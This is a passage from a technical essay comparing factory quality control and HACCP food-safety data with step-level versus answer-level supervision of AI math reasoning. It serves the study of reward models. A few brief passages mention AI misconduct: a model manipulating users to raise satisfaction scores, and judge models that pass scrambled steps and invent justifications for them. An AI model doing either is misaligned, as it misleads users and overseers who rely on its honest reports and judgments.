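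Garvin found that exhaustive testing did not guarantee high quality, which supports Deming's first claim. The differences that did matter fit the second less well. Flower mentions how a factory handled layoffs and seniority, and the length of its production runs. Kirkus Reviews' 1987 review of Garvin's book *Managing Quality* adds design, choice of suppliers, labor relations, training and government support for standardization. According to Quality Magazine, Garvin blamed poor designs, defective materials, shoddy workmanship and outdated equipment in his 1986 paper. Statistical process control is at most one of these many factors. Garvin also compared factories as he found them, so he could not show what would happen if one of them changed only its method.

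*Commercial Quality Assurance Practices Offer Improvements for DOD* (1996) gives figures for companies that did change. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programs for the US Congress, visited successful manufacturers that had replaced end inspection with prevention. These manufacturers reported that defects had fallen by 34% to 90% and the number of inspectors by 25% to 94%. However, the figures are self-reported, and the GAO chose the companies for their reputation. The companies had also redesigned their products to be easier to make and built closer relations with key suppliers, and the GAO credits the results to all of these changes together.

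One of its observations comes closer to a controlled comparison. A company made similar military and commercial products in the same building. The commercial line used process control and kept reducing its inspections. The military line had at least four test stations, took about ten days longer and inspected every finished item, although company officials said its quality was not in question. The comparison holds the company and the type of product constant, but it measures time, not defects.

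The GAO's military cases show the limits of improving only the work on the factory floor. Rework and repair took up 40% of the labor on the first five production C-17 transport planes. An industry panel found an "inspection mentality", with only 10% of quality spending going to prevention. But the GAO also blames the military for routinely starting production before designs were complete, a problem that control charts can't fix.

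MacDuffie and Pil (2012) took more care to separate these causes when they measured the quality of car assembly plants. They used owners' reports but counted only defects that the plant controlled, such as paint flaws and water leaks. They left out faults in engines, transmissions and other parts that they attributed to the vehicle's design or to component suppliers. A fair test of step-level supervision must also separate causes. If the developer switches to a better base model or cleaner data at the same time, any improvement could come from that change or from the supervision.

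### Salmonella before and after HACCP

Food regulators have applied process control across a whole industry and published the results. Under hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP), a food plant lists what could contaminate its product at each stage and identifies the stages where it can prevent or reduce that contamination. At those stages, it sets limits on something measurable, such as temperature, and acts when a reading crosses them. Of the industrial methods discussed here, HACCP is the closest to supervising a model's reasoning steps.

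The US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) issued its HACCP rule for meat and poultry in 1996. The rule's limits on Salmonella took effect in large plants in January 1998 and in the smallest two years later. Inspectors sent samples of raw products to the agency's laboratories. The results appear in two FSIS reports, *Progress Report on Salmonella Testing of Raw Meat and Poultry Products, 1998-2003* and *Progress Report on Salmonella and Campylobacter Testing* (2021).

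| Share of samples with Salmonella | Broiler chickens, all plants | Broiler chickens, large plants | Ground beef, all plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 20.0% | – | 7.5% |
| 1998 | 10.8% | 10.8% | 6.4% |
| 2000 | 9.1% | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| 2003 | 12.8% | 12.2% | 1.7% |
| 2005 | 16.3% | 14.7% | 1.1% |
| 2014 | 3.8% | 1.1% | 1.6% |

(FSIS changed how it selected plants in 2006 and considers it inappropriate to compare results from before and after.)

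In the first years under HACCP, contamination of broilers (chickens raised for meat) fell by almost half, and by 2003 contamination was below its earlier level in all seven kinds of meat that FSIS tested. FSIS says only that the differences "may reflect" HACCP. It weighted the earlier figures by each plant's output but not the later ones, and it sampled different plants each year. The change in weighting probably understates the improvement, because small plants had more contamination and counted for more in the later figures than their share of output.

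The rise after 2000 is harder to explain away. Among large broiler plants alone, the share of positive samples almost doubled in five years, even though HACCP was in force throughout. Contamination of ground beef kept falling over the same period. The plants' controls were not enough to keep contamination of chicken at the level it had first reached.

In 2006 FSIS began testing more often at the plants with the worst results, and in 2011 it tightened the limit for chicken. The share of samples testing positive fell from 11.4% in 2006 to 3.8% in 2014. This second fall supports checking the product at least as much as it supports controlling the process. The original rule also combined the two, because it required plants to meet limits on contaminated samples, so the American data don't show the effect of HACCP alone.

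The evidence on illness is divided. Food Safety News' *HACCP Credited for Reducing Salmonella Cases from Chicken* (2012) reports a government study that compared food-poisoning data before and after the rule and estimated that HACCP prevented 190,000 cases from broilers in the late 1990s. *Visual Analytics for Epidemiologists* examined hospital admissions for Salmonella among Americans aged 65 and over. Admissions were falling by 0.0009 cases per million people per week before HACCP, which it dates from early 1997, and by the same amount afterwards. In these data, a simple before-and-after comparison would have made an existing decline look like an effect of HACCP. But this is a weak test, because its margins of error are so wide that HACCP could have doubled the rate of decline undetected, and because chicken is only one source of Salmonella.

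Sweden's record has the same problem of overlapping changes. Its feed producers adopted HACCP voluntarily in 1984 and had to use it from 1991. According to *The Importance of Hazard Analysis by Critical Control Point*, the government also made testing of broiler flocks compulsory in 1984 and stopped compensating farmers for the infected flocks they destroyed. The number of infected flocks did not change noticeably in the next four years.

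### Certificates and paperwork

ISO 9000 is a family of international standards for managing quality. Independent auditors certify that a company has a well-documented quality system. Most of the companies the GAO visited had a certificate, but they treated it as a baseline. The GAO attributes their lower defect rates to what they did beyond the standard in design, process control and work with suppliers.

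That leaves open whether certification improved any product. A company can document a bad procedure, follow it faithfully, and produce the same defect every time. To measure the effect of certification, researchers would have to track defect rates at newly certified companies and similar uncertified ones over the same years. Comparing the two groups at a single date would mislead, because well-run companies may be more likely to apply, and the GAO notes that some customers had begun to demand certification.

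Total quality management, a broader movement to involve whole companies in improving quality, provides better evidence of a gap between stated and actual practice. In *Partial Quality Management*, Kolesar writes that when he looked closely at companies with such programs, he found an "enormous" difference between their public claims and what they did. MIT Sloan Management Review's *TQM's Challenge to Management Theory and Practice* describes programs that brought some tangible improvements but then collapsed as senior managers turned to other priorities and employees grew skeptical. An AI developer who reports only that reviewers looked at every reasoning step offers the same kind of evidence as a quality certificate.

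### Factories still test finished products

The best factories still test what they make, so they have not followed the third point literally. Baudin writes that even the best carmakers test every engine before fitting it, and that people still inspect the paint by eye. When a reader asked him which companies had followed the third point, he answered that all the major car companies had done so in the 1980s. They still inspected, he said, but the main purpose had changed from filtering out bad units to controlling and learning.

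Deming accepted final inspection where nobody knows how to build quality into the process, and gave integrated circuits as an example. Baudin adds that this was still true of chips in 2012, when they mattered far more to the economy. Baudin's older example is lead shot. Manufacturers pour molten lead through a sieve, roll the solidified drops down chutes, keep the ones that are round enough to roll properly and melt down the rest. The process is crude, but the test is cheap and a failed drop costs almost nothing, so there is little reason to control the process more tightly. The same reasoning applies where a developer has an equally cheap and exact test for a model's answers.

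Baudin also faults Deming for treating human inspection and automatic testing as the same thing. Human inspectors get tired, and they rely on each other when several check the same item. Well-calibrated test equipment gives consistent results, although someone still has to program it to test for the right things.

Deming opposed inspection less strictly in practice than his slogan suggests. His *Statistical Control of Quality in Japan* lists, among the uses of statistics, acceptance sampling "where appropriate" to guarantee a level of quality.

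### When process control earned trust

A factory can hold a variable steady and gain nothing, so it first needs evidence that the variable affects quality. Garvin told Flower about a phone company that for years judged its service by how quickly callers got a dial tone, and scored about 95%. When it asked its customers, it learned that they cared about how clear the line was and didn't mind any wait under 25 seconds. American poultry regulators are still working on this question. The Poultry Site's *USDA launches Salmonella pilot project for raw poultry plants* (2026) describes a trial in which plants can choose between critical control points and biomapping, which means measuring bacteria at several points along the line to see where contamination rises or falls. For a model's reasoning, the corresponding evidence would be that solutions with better-scored steps are more often sound.

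The process must also be stable. Deming points out that nobody can calculate what a process is capable of until it is in control. Once the special causes are gone, its output varies like random draws from a single supply, and last month's 2% becomes a reasonable forecast for next month. A model in the middle of training is not stable in this sense.

A stable process can be worse than it looks if the measurements are wrong. Inspectors test a chicken carcass for Salmonella by rinsing it and analyzing the liquid. Plants treat carcasses with sanitizer, and some of it was getting into the samples and killing the bacteria before the laboratory could find them. In 2016 FSIS switched to a rinse that neutralizes the sanitizer. *Comparison in the Recovery of Salmonella from Poultry Slaughter Establishments* (Williams and Hretz, 2018) compared more than 9,000 samples from before the change with more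 than 9,000 from after it, at 210 plants. The share of positives rose from 1.9% to 5.8%. If the chickens themselves had not changed, the old test was missing about two-thirds of the positives the new one would have found, and the 3.8% for 2014 was probably too low as well. This error did not involve cheating, though companies have also falsified inspection data. The effect varied by company, so the old test had also distorted comparisons between companies.

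Measurements can also indicate a problem where there is none. Beach (2026) reports in *Consumer Reports wants USDA to release information about Salmonella testing* that the US Department of Agriculture had approved some Salmonella tests that it now considers unsatisfactory because of false positives.

Finally, the industries that earned trust kept testing some of the finished product as an audit, which can reveal failures in the controls or measurements that nobody noticed at the time. Regulators still add such tests after a disaster. *USDA to expand testing at deli counters* (Beach, 2026) links the expanded testing to a deadly 2024 Listeria outbreak that investigators traced to Boar's Head deli meat.

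An audit can be much smaller than a full inspection, but a single small audit is weak evidence. Under the 2011 limit for chicken, a plant passes if no more than 5 of 51 samples contain Salmonella. That limit corresponds to a contamination rate of 7.5%. A plant with twice that rate would still pass about one audit in five, but it would pass three in a row less than 1% of the time.

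## Does checking the steps catch errors that checking the answer misses?

Labelling steps costs far more than comparing an answer with an answer key, so it is only worth doing if it catches errors the key misses. The first two experiments in this line of research seemed to give conflicting results. Step-level supervision improved the reasoning but hardly changed the answers in the experiment that used easy problems. It did improve the answers in the other, which used harder problems, but the researchers didn't measure the reasoning.

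### Grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained a model with 70 billion weights on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose answers are whole numbers. Their most outcome-based method started from a model that had seen only five worked examples. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, the team trained it on the ones with the right answer, and they repeated this for several rounds. Their simplest process-based method trained the model to imitate full solutions written by people. (This is a looser kind of step-level supervision than judging each step, but it does show the model every step.)

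For each method they reported, annotators then checked the steps of 200 solutions with correct answers.

| Trained on | Final solution chosen by | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
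| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

(A majority vote takes the most common answer among the 96 attempts.)

With a majority vote, a model trained on right answers and one trained on human-written solutions gave almost the same answers, but the first had more faulty steps behind them. The exact difference is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed about what was faulty. If both had to object, the share judged faulty was 7.9% for the model trained on right answers and 4.8% for the one trained on human-written solutions. If one objection was enough, the shares were 31.7% and 18.0%.

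The last two rows test step labels more directly, and their error rates are nearly the same: 4.4% and 3.5%, or about nine and seven of 200 solutions. This was a weak trial of step labels, because the process reward model had only 1,560 annotated solutions and started from the outcome model's weights. Still, a reward model trained only on answers already filtered out most of the faulty reasoning. Using its scores as the reward in training also reduced the share of right answers with a faulty step, from 12.4% to 5.5%, in the model that had started from only five worked examples.

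One clue to the reason is that the outcome model's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. Part of the difference may also come from the outcome labels. If a solution goes wrong at line five, its label marks lines one to four as failures too, but a model cannot predict that error from line one. The team also warns that the finding may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

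### Competition problems

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, used the harder MATH dataset of competition problems. For each of 500 test problems, a fixed model wrote up to 1,860 solutions, and a reward model picked one. The best process reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. It clearly beat both the outcome reward model and a majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from recent school and competition exams, which the models could not have seen before, the process model's picks were right 72.9% of the time, the outcome model's 63.8% and the majority's 61.3%. (The researchers called this a negative alignment tax, because the method they considered safer also performed better.)

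This was not yet a fair comparison of the labels. The outcome model was trained on about ten times as many solutions, but the process model's were chosen to be more informative. The team had sent its labellers mostly solutions that the current process model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since each of these had to contain a mistake the model had missed. They later estimated that this selection made each label worth about 2.6 ordinary ones.

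For a controlled comparison, the researchers trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions and changed only the labels. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used the large process reward model to generate labels instead. Some small models were trained on its labels for individual steps, others on its single label for each whole solution, and the rest on labels based on the answer key.

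Comparing training on step verdicts with training on whole-solution verdicts isolates the value of knowing where the mistake is. The harm done by counting solutions as correct when they reach the right answer through wrong reasoning can be isolated by comparing whole-solution verdicts with the answer key. When the small models chose among 500 solutions, those trained on step verdicts did best at every size of training set, and those trained on whole-solution verdicts did noticeably better than those trained on the key.

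Lightman and colleagues thought the answer key was at a disadvantage because MATH arguably has more of these lucky solutions than other tasks would, so they preferred whole-solution verdicts as the baseline for outcome supervision. That choice is reasonable for measuring what locating errors adds. But a developer who has only an answer key can't get such verdicts without first building a good step checker, so the larger gap is the relevant one for that developer.

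"Let's Verify Step by Step" attributes its conflict with Uesato's result to the amount of labelling. In its data, a few step labels worked about as well as many answer labels, and step labels did better as their number grew. However, each chosen solution was graded by its final answer, so the experiment shows that step labels helped to find right answers but not how many of those answers had faulty steps behind them.

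### Where step labels come from

The 800,000 labels in Lightman's experiment came from people. Most later studies have used cheaper sources, which do not all measure the same thing.

| Source | What the label records | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Whether a person thinks the step is correct | Experts disagree about hard problems |
| Rollouts | How often a particular model reaches the right answer from there | A false step passes if the answer survives it |
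| A model as judge | Whether another model thinks the step is correct | The judge repeats the solver's error or trusts the answer |
| A formal checker | Whether the step follows by fixed logical rules | The formal statement differs from what the solver meant |

Human labels are less certain than their usual use as the standard suggests. Lightman's team accepted labellers who agreed with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. In a later project, annotators with doctoral-level mathematics became hesitant about Olympiad problems they were unsure how to solve.

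To get a rollout label for a step, a developer cuts a solution off after that step and has a model finish it several times. The label is the share of these attempts that end in the right answer, or simply "correct" if any of them does. Math-Shepherd, an early and widely copied method, works this way. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how OmegaPRM, another such method, saves computation with a binary search. It tests the middle of a failed solution. If some rollouts from there succeed, it looks for the error in the second half, and otherwise in the first. With 16 steps, it needs about four tests instead of 16. The search only works if the first error makes success impossible from then on, which was not the case for the baker whose two mistakes cancelled out.

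A rollout label does not measure correctness, as a small example shows. Suppose the question is whether 221 is prime. It is not, because 13 × 17 = 221. One solution begins, "221 = 11 × 21, so it has smaller factors." This is false, since 11 × 21 is 231, but nearly every continuation will reach the right answer, that 221 is not prime, so the step scores close to 100%. Another solution begins, "221 is not divisible by 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11." This is true and useful, but a weak model may well stop checking there and conclude that 221 is prime. If it does so in six of eight rollouts, the true step scores 25%.

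Marking a step "correct" if any of eight rollouts from it succeeds can still mislabel both wrong and sound steps. If the model recovers from a wrong step 20% of the time, at least one of the eight rollouts succeeds with probability $1 - 0.8^8 \approx 83\%$, and the wrong step gets the label "correct". If a sound step leaves so much hard work that the model succeeds only 5% of the time, all eight fail with probability $0.95^8 \approx 66\%$, and the sound step gets the label "incorrect". These labels therefore become less accurate as problems get harder for the model that completes the solutions.

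### Finding the first error

To test whether checkers can find mistakes, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected 3,400 solutions written by 12 openly available models. Experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or certified that it had none. Three experts had to agree, out of at most five, and the team discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly for lack of agreement. This probably removed some of the hardest cases.

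The score on ProcessBench, called F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one for locating the first error in faulty solutions and one for passing sound ones. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two. A checker that passes every sound solution but locates the first error in only 20% of faulty ones scores 33, and a checker that passes every solution, including the faulty ones, scores zero.

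The test also shows how much an answer check misses. The problems came from four datasets, and the share of right answers with at least one wrong step rose with difficulty:

- 3.5% on GSM8K
- 18.8% on MATH
- 32.2% on OlympiadBench
- 51.8% on Omni-MATH, which also contains Olympiad problems

This rise helps to explain why step labels could add so little on Uesato's grade-school problems. The annotators counted missing justifications as errors, and many errors leave the main argument intact, so the rise does not mean that half of the right answers to Olympiad problems were lucky. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* found the main argument intact in 22 of the 24 cases it sorted. It also reports that giving a monitor the reference answer does not help the monitor find errors of this kind.

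Most of the process reward models available in 2024 did badly. The open ones that Zheng and colleagues tested scored between 27 and 42. A model they trained on Lightman's human labels scored 56.5. General-purpose models given only an instruction to review the solution did better still. GPT-4o scored 61.9, and o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 87.9.

### Labels that pick answers and miss errors

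Several of the same researchers, from the Alibaba team that builds the Qwen models, then tried to find out what was wrong with the labels. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained otherwise similar process reward models on labels from three sources. They tested each model on ProcessBench and also had it choose among eight solutions to each problem in seven other test sets.

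| Source of labels | Training solutions | Right answers when choosing among eight | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The sources rank in opposite orders on the two tests. They differ only slightly in the answer column, where all three models did slightly worse than a majority vote, which got 66.2%. The differences in locating errors are large, and the human labels gave the best results with less than a third of the data.

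Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to how people usually grade such choices. A right answer counts as a success even if the reasoning is flawed, so a process reward model can lose points for correctly marking down such a solution, while a model that overlooks the flaw does not. The scores of several published process reward models fit this explanation. In more than 40% of the solutions, they gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the answer. Since the lowest score largely determines the choice, these models were working more like outcome reward models.

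The results by difficulty are consistent with how rollouts label steps. On grade-school problems, where the completing model usually succeeds from any sound step, rollout labels gave a higher F1 than human labels (74 against 68). On Omni-MATH, rollout labels gave an F1 of 20 and human labels gave 44, even though the human labels covered only problems from the easier MATH dataset.

To fix this, the team kept only the solutions where the rollouts and a judging model agreed on where the error was, about 40% of them. The filtered set gave roughly the same F1 as the judge's labels on the full set. With more data and the same filter, they trained process reward models that scored 73.5 and 78.3.

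### Step checkers that never saw a step label

By 2026, researchers had trained good step checkers without any step labels from people. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* uses the probabilities that an ordinary language model gives to marks placed after each step, a plus for correct and a minus for wrong. The score for the claim that step $j$ contains the first error is

$$S(j) = \log p_j^{-} + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^{+},$$

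where $p_t^{+}$ and $p_t^{-}$ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step $t$. The researchers score several solutions together, so that the marks on some serve as examples for the others, and then train a process reward model to choose the claims with the highest scores. Its F1 on ProcessBench averages 48, compared with 37 when the original model scores each solution separately. This is an improvement, but well below the best models trained on step labels.

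Another approach replaces human labels with repeated judging. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had one model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. In a sample of 788 steps, the votes matched the researchers' own labels 89% of the time, while single checks matched them 76% of the time. A process reward model trained on the votes scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 66.4 for one trained on labels from a judge that checked each solution once but could see the correct answer. Seeing the answer biased the judge, which passed flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and rejected sound steps in solutions that did not. If all 16 checks made the same mistake, it would still end up in the labels.

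The most surprising result relates to Uesato's finding about outcome models. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to review solutions. It writes out its reasoning, then judges each step and the whole solution. They rewarded it based only on whether its overall verdict was right. After training on 3,200 solutions, its F1 for locating errors rose from 60.3 to 85.2, higher than that of any process reward model they compared it with.

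The improvement depended on written reasoning. The same training raised a similar small model's F1 by 13.9 points when it could reason before giving its verdicts, but by only 0.7 points when it had to give them immediately. Older methods that learn step scores from answers without written reasoning reached an F1 of only about 45, even with 197,000 solutions.

Fan and colleagues explain this with an inequality from information theory:

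$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R).$$

The left side is the information that the written review $Z$ carries about the true step labels $Y$, beyond what the model's initial reading $R$ of the solution contains. On the right, $H(D \mid R)$ is the uncertainty after this reading about whether the solution is correct, $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty that corresponds to the reviewer's error rate $P_e$, and $H(D \mid Y,R)$ is the uncertainty about the solution's correctness that would remain even if the step labels were known. Suppose half the solutions are wrong, a first reading gives no hint of which, and the step labels fully determine whether a solution is correct. If the reviewer's overall verdict is wrong 10% of the time, the review must contain at least $1 - 0.47 - 0 = 0.53$ bits of information about the steps.

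The inequality does not guarantee that a review will get better at locating errors. A review that established only that there was an error somewhere would satisfy it, because that is also information about the step labels. The improvement in locating errors is therefore an experimental finding, and it did not occur reliably in every model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept getting better at the overall verdict while its F1 peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues suspect that it had learned a shortcut for recognizing failed solutions without checking them properly.

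Step labels still help in other designs. Among the models compared in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the one with the most step-level training data was best at finding errors, and one trained on automatically guessed labels did very badly.

### Frontier models as step checkers

Fan and colleagues also tested two commercial models, both since superseded, by simply asking them to review the solutions. GPT-5.4 scored 79.4 on ProcessBench and Claude 4.7 Opus scored 79.3, both below the much older o1-mini, so a model's general ability does not determine how well it checks steps. The solutions in ProcessBench came from 2024 models, which may make different mistakes from current models.

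*Hard2Verify* (2025) tests checkers on open-ended, frontier-level mathematics. GPT-5 did best at both judging steps and finding the first error, while Gemini 2.5 Pro came close at judging steps but was weaker at finding the first error. The strongest models found the first error more often when they judged every step in turn than when they had to name the faulty step directly, but judging every step could make weaker models' results worse. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) finds that small models do worse than frontier models on full proofs mainly because they miss more errors, rather than because they raise more false alarms.

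A model that can solve a problem may check a solution's answer instead of its steps. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* gave reasoning models solutions with correct answers but scrambled or missing steps.

In one case from this 2026 paper, the judge solved the problem from scratch, confirmed the answer and passed the solution without detecting that its steps were out of order. In another, the judge detected the wrong order but made up a justification for it and gave full marks.

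### Better answers or better reasoning?

Step checking often has only a small advantage in choosing answers. Zhang and colleagues compared their largest process reward model with an outcome reward model of the same size. When choosing among eight solutions, the process model picked a right answer 69.3% of the time and the outcome model 68.9%. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, the process model scored 78.3 and the outcome model 38.9. The two models had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, but Fan and colleagues saw the same pattern within a single model. Their training raised its F1 by 25 points but its success at choosing among eight solutions by only half a point, from 72.8% to 73.3%.

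How much checking steps improves final answers depends on the model that writes the solutions. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports gains of up to 6.9 points over majority voting when a one-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, and much smaller gains with larger models, whose majority votes were already hard to beat. Lightman's large gains came from choosing among many more solutions to problems that the generator often got wrong.

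Step checkers can also improve answers when they supply the reward in training. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model with rewards from the unsupervised process model, and it scored 47.4% across six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% when the rewards were for matching the answer key. About a third of that gap comes from one extra problem solved on each of two 30-problem exams, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The checker reviewed the steps, but its reward was a single verdict on the whole solution, so the improvement came from a better judgment of the result.

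Checking the steps has a larger advantage in catching faulty reasoning, and the advantage grows with difficulty. Of the Omni-MATH solutions with right answers, 52% contain a wrong step, and an answer check accepts them all. The 7-billion-weight process model trained on human labels locates the error in 28% of the faulty solutions and wrongly rejects 14% of the sound ones, which would reduce the faulty share among accepted solutions to about 47%. The best model from Zhang and colleagues locates the error in 64% and wrongly rejects 21%, which would reduce the faulty share to about 33%. The true shares may be lower, because a checker that flags the wrong step in a faulty solution still rejects it.

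Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared outcome and process models in 14 subjects and found that the pattern from mathematics did not carry over. Process models that wrote out their reasoning tolerated mislabelled steps in mathematics, but such steps made them perform worse in other subjects. In tests on agents that search the web or use software tools, Fan's method raised accuracy at finding the first error from 43.7% to 49.1%, a much smaller gain than in mathematics. An agent can fail by omitting a necessary action, in which case there may be no wrong step to find.

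Uesato and colleagues expected outcomes and processes to diverge more outside mathematics. A wrong step in arithmetic usually spoils the answer, but a model that manipulates a user may get a higher satisfaction score from that user. Checking only the answer would reward the manipulation, so checking steps could be more useful in such tasks than in mathematics, if the checker can recognize the bad step.

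## When must a learner be told which steps were wrong?

A developer who has only final answers must work out which steps led to each success or failure. This is the credit assignment problem. Step labels solve it directly but cost more, and two recent theories seem to disagree about when a learner needs them. In one, a learner can learn nearly as much from outcomes as from step labels if the training data are varied enough. In the other, outcomes provide almost no information about the early steps of a long chain. The theories differ in what the learner can observe and what it must learn.

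### Recovering step rewards from totals

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) study a learner that receives a fixed collection of past attempts. For each attempt, it sees every step but only one total score, which they treat as the sum of hidden step rewards. The learner uses least squares to find the step rewards whose sums best match the totals. It then fills in the missing rewards in a second batch of attempts and trains on that batch as if someone had labelled the steps.

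A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing the next step. Let $J(\pi)$ be its true average total and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ its average total according to the fitted rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for any policy,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of attempts, and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. $C(\pi)$ measures how poorly the data cover what the policy does, and $\lesssim$ omits a constant factor. The error bound falls with the square root of the number of attempts and rises with the length of the chain and with poor coverage. If coverage stays the same, doubling the length requires at most eight times as many attempts to keep the same bound. This is what "no harder, up to polynomial factors" means. If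 the requirement instead grew exponentially, by 10% for each extra step, going from 100 steps to 200 would multiply it by almost 14,000.

The rewards fitted to individual steps can be wrong even when their totals are right. Suppose an attempt consists of choosing A or B and then C or D, with true rewards of 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. Adding 0.1 to the rewards for A and B and subtracting 0.1 from those for C and D leaves all four possible totals unchanged. The totals therefore can't show which version is true, but either version leads the learner to the best choices, because A has a higher reward than B and C has a higher reward than D in both.

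The proof extends this idea to long chains. Given the state in the middle of an attempt, the steps before and after it vary independently. Errors in the two halves can then cancel on all the paths through that state only if each half's error is nearly constant, and a constant error doesn't affect which path is best. The theorem therefore supports a guarantee about results, but it doesn't guarantee that the learner will find out whether step A was correct.

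### What the data must cover

The coverage term compares how often the new policy and the old data reach the same situation and make the same choice there:

$$C(\pi) = \max_{h,\,s,\,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s_h,a_h)}{d^{\text{data}}(s_h,a_h)},$$

where $d(s_h,a_h)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ at step $h$ and taking action $a$. If the new policy does something in half of its attempts and the data contain it in only 5%, the ratio is 10, and the learner needs ten times as many attempts as with perfect coverage. If the data never contain it, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee disappears.

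A cruder analysis would compare the probabilities of whole attempts. Suppose that each of 20 steps offers two options, that the data contain both equally often, and that the new policy always takes the first. If the state doesn't record earlier choices, the ratio is 2 for a single step and $2^{20}$, or about a million, for the whole attempt. Jia and colleagues' main achievement is showing that only the single-step ratio matters.

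A language model's state, however, is usually the text so far, which records every earlier choice. After 20 choices, only one attempt in a million contains the new policy's exact text, so the ratio is a million again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem for methods that treat each token (a small piece of text) as an action. To benefit from the theorem, a learner must recognize that two differently worded solutions have reached the same point. The theorem does not establish whether trained networks do this well.

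A learner that gathers its own data can also leave gaps in what the data cover. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-step example. The first step always earns 0.20, and the second earns 0.20 for option one or 0.19 for option two. A rival explanation is that the first step earns nothing and the second earns 0.38 for option one or 0.39 for option two. Under both explanations, option two totals 0.39. A learner that adopts the rival explanation keeps choosing option two, so it never sees option one's total of 0.40, which would prove that explanation wrong.

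The paper's algorithm avoids this problem by estimating rewards and future prospects together and favoring optimistic estimates, so it tries options that might turn out better. If some possible data set would cover all the policies well, the algorithm needs only about $H$ times as many attempts as a standard algorithm that sees the reward for each step.

### Rewarding progress instead of position

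Rollout labels estimate the chance of success after a step. Reinforcement learning researchers call this chance the step's Q-value. A step's advantage is its Q-value minus the chance of success before the step, so it measures how much the step helped. Both quantities depend on which policy finishes the solution.

Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy, even a poor one, works as a step reward. If we add up one policy's advantages along another policy's attempts, the average sum equals the difference between the two policies' average total rewards, so maximizing the sum is the same as maximizing success. They also prove that Q-values can fail as step rewards, giving an example in which training on them leaves the total reward at least a third below the maximum.

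In an invented example, a model can choose between two methods. The routine one succeeds 60% of the time, whatever the model does next. The harder one succeeds if the model gets the next step right and fails otherwise, and the current model gets that step right only 10% of the time. The current model chooses each method half the time, so its overall success rate is 35%.

| Path | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages | True chance of success |
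|---|---|---|---|
| Routine method | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 60% |
| Harder method, then the right step | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 | −0.25 + 0.9 = 0.65 | 100% |

Adding Q-values counts the routine method's prospect of success twice and makes the method look better. Adding advantages puts the methods in the right order, and each sum equals the method's true chance of success minus the original 35%.

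A rollout label can be useful for ranking finished solutions even if it should not be added up in training. Using the change in the label from one step to the next is safer, if the developer can estimate that change accurately in the states the trained model will reach. Neither the label nor the change measures whether a step is true.

### When a total conceals everything useful

Chen and colleagues also prove that step rewards sometimes make learning exponentially easier, even in a task with only two steps. In their construction, the learner has to find a secret direction $v$ in a space with $d$ dimensions. It picks a direction $a$ and receives two rewards:

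$$r_1 = \tfrac13\big[\max(0,\, a\cdot v - b) + a\cdot v + 1\big], \qquad r_2 = \tfrac13\big[1 - a\cdot v\big].$$

The product $a\cdot v$ measures how close the guess is to the secret. The second reward shows the learner whether its guesses are getting closer, so the number of attempts it needs grows only with the square of $d$. In the total reward, however, the two $a\cdot v$ terms cancel, leaving ⅔ for every candidate direction except the secret one, which earns 7/9 on average. A learner that sees only the total must try the candidates one by one, and their number grows exponentially with $d$. With 100 dimensions, the construction allows about 640 million candidates.

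This doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues' result, because no data set of reasonable size covers 640 million separate choices well. It does show that poor coverage can make learning exponentially worse, and that step rewards can fix this. The exact cancellation is artificial, but something similar happens whenever a gain at one step leads to a loss at another, such as when an agent saves time early by leaving work it must do later.

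### How the signal from an early step fades

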